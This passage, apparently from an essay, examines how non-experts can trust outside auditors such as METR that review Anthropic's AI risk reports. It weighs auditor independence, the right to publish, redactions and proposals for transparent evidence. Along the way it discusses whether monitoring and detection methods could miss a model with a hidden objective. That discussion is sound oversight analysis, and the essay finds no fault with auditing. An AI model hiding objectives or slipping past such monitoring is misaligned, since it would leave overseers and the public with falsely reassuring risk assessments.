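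The doubts about detection matter for the same reason as Helen's calculation about silence. If Anthropic's methods would probably have produced a reassuring result even if the risk had been higher, that result is weak evidence that the risk was low. A user can accept METR's best guess and still be much less certain than the word "low" suggests.

METR's remark about monitoring is an example of delegated sensitivity. The public could not see the withheld examples, so it had no access to the defeater. METR saw the examples and told the public that they made the monitoring look worse. Readers can therefore trust the monitoring less, although they can't judge for themselves how much less.

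### Whether auditors only move the problem

If Helen relies on METR to tell her whether she can trust Anthropic, she needs a reason to trust METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that she lacks a good one because METR is not independent, has too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest, and suspects that METR would have to withdraw if the same rules applied to it.

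Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators include expertise and independence (*An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic, 2026). Evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. These independence conditions cover money and control, but friendship can bias an evaluator who has no money at stake.

Gyges is right that relying on auditors moves the problem, but the new problem may be easier. Helen can't tell whether a model has a hidden objective, but she has a better chance of learning who pays an auditor, what the auditor could examine, and whether the company could stop it from publishing. Goldman recommends that novices look at these interests and circumstances when they choose between experts.

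The October review partly meets that standard. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions during the publication process. This is more reassuring about the published review than about reviews in general, because the public might never see one that a company vetoed.

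An auditor's past findings are also evidence. METR has published things that Anthropic can't have welcomed, including the miscounted survey answer. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) described another disagreement, over whether the company's July models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR thought it plausible that they had. But it still accepted the company's conclusion about catastrophic risk in this review, as it had in May and October. It also accepted the company's conclusion in its March review (METR, 2026), where its confidence depended partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. METR's criticisms are good evidence that its staff read carefully and report faults, but weaker evidence that it would announce a high risk if it found one, since it has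 not had to in these reviews.

A second auditor would help if it worked independently of the first, as with Goldman's experts. The UK AI Security Institute itself ran Claude Mythos 5, so its findings add evidence to a review that relied on Anthropic's report.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, proposes a way to reduce how much anyone has to trust auditors. Cotra, who is involved in METR's work, thinks it is too early to focus on verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce their own evidence and publish as much of it as possible, along with their methods. Other scientists would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could check the reasoning and reach their own conclusions. This would make it easier to tell good evaluators from bad ones and harder for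 companies to get away with hiring friendly ones.

Her proposal would also mean that Helen no longer relies on one organisation's judgement. Helen will probably never read the evidence, but scientists who compete with METR or dislike Anthropic would have a reason to read it and announce any mistakes. Her trust would still not rest on something she has checked herself, but neither does her trust in the pharmacist, whose knowledge came from teachers and researchers she has never met.

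Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but unlike a bank regulator, METR can't compel the company to do anything. For delegated sensitivity, this lack of authority matters less than the right to publish, because users can withdraw their trust without anyone's permission. If Anthropic ended METR's access, that would be a system-level defeater, as long as the public heard about it. But a catastrophe could also harm people who never chose to use Claude. They have no trust to withdraw, so they would need someone with the power to stop the company.

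Companies also have reasons to keep some evidence secret. For the November assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside scientists can't check which interpretation was best, so on that question they are in nearly the same position as Helen and have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement.
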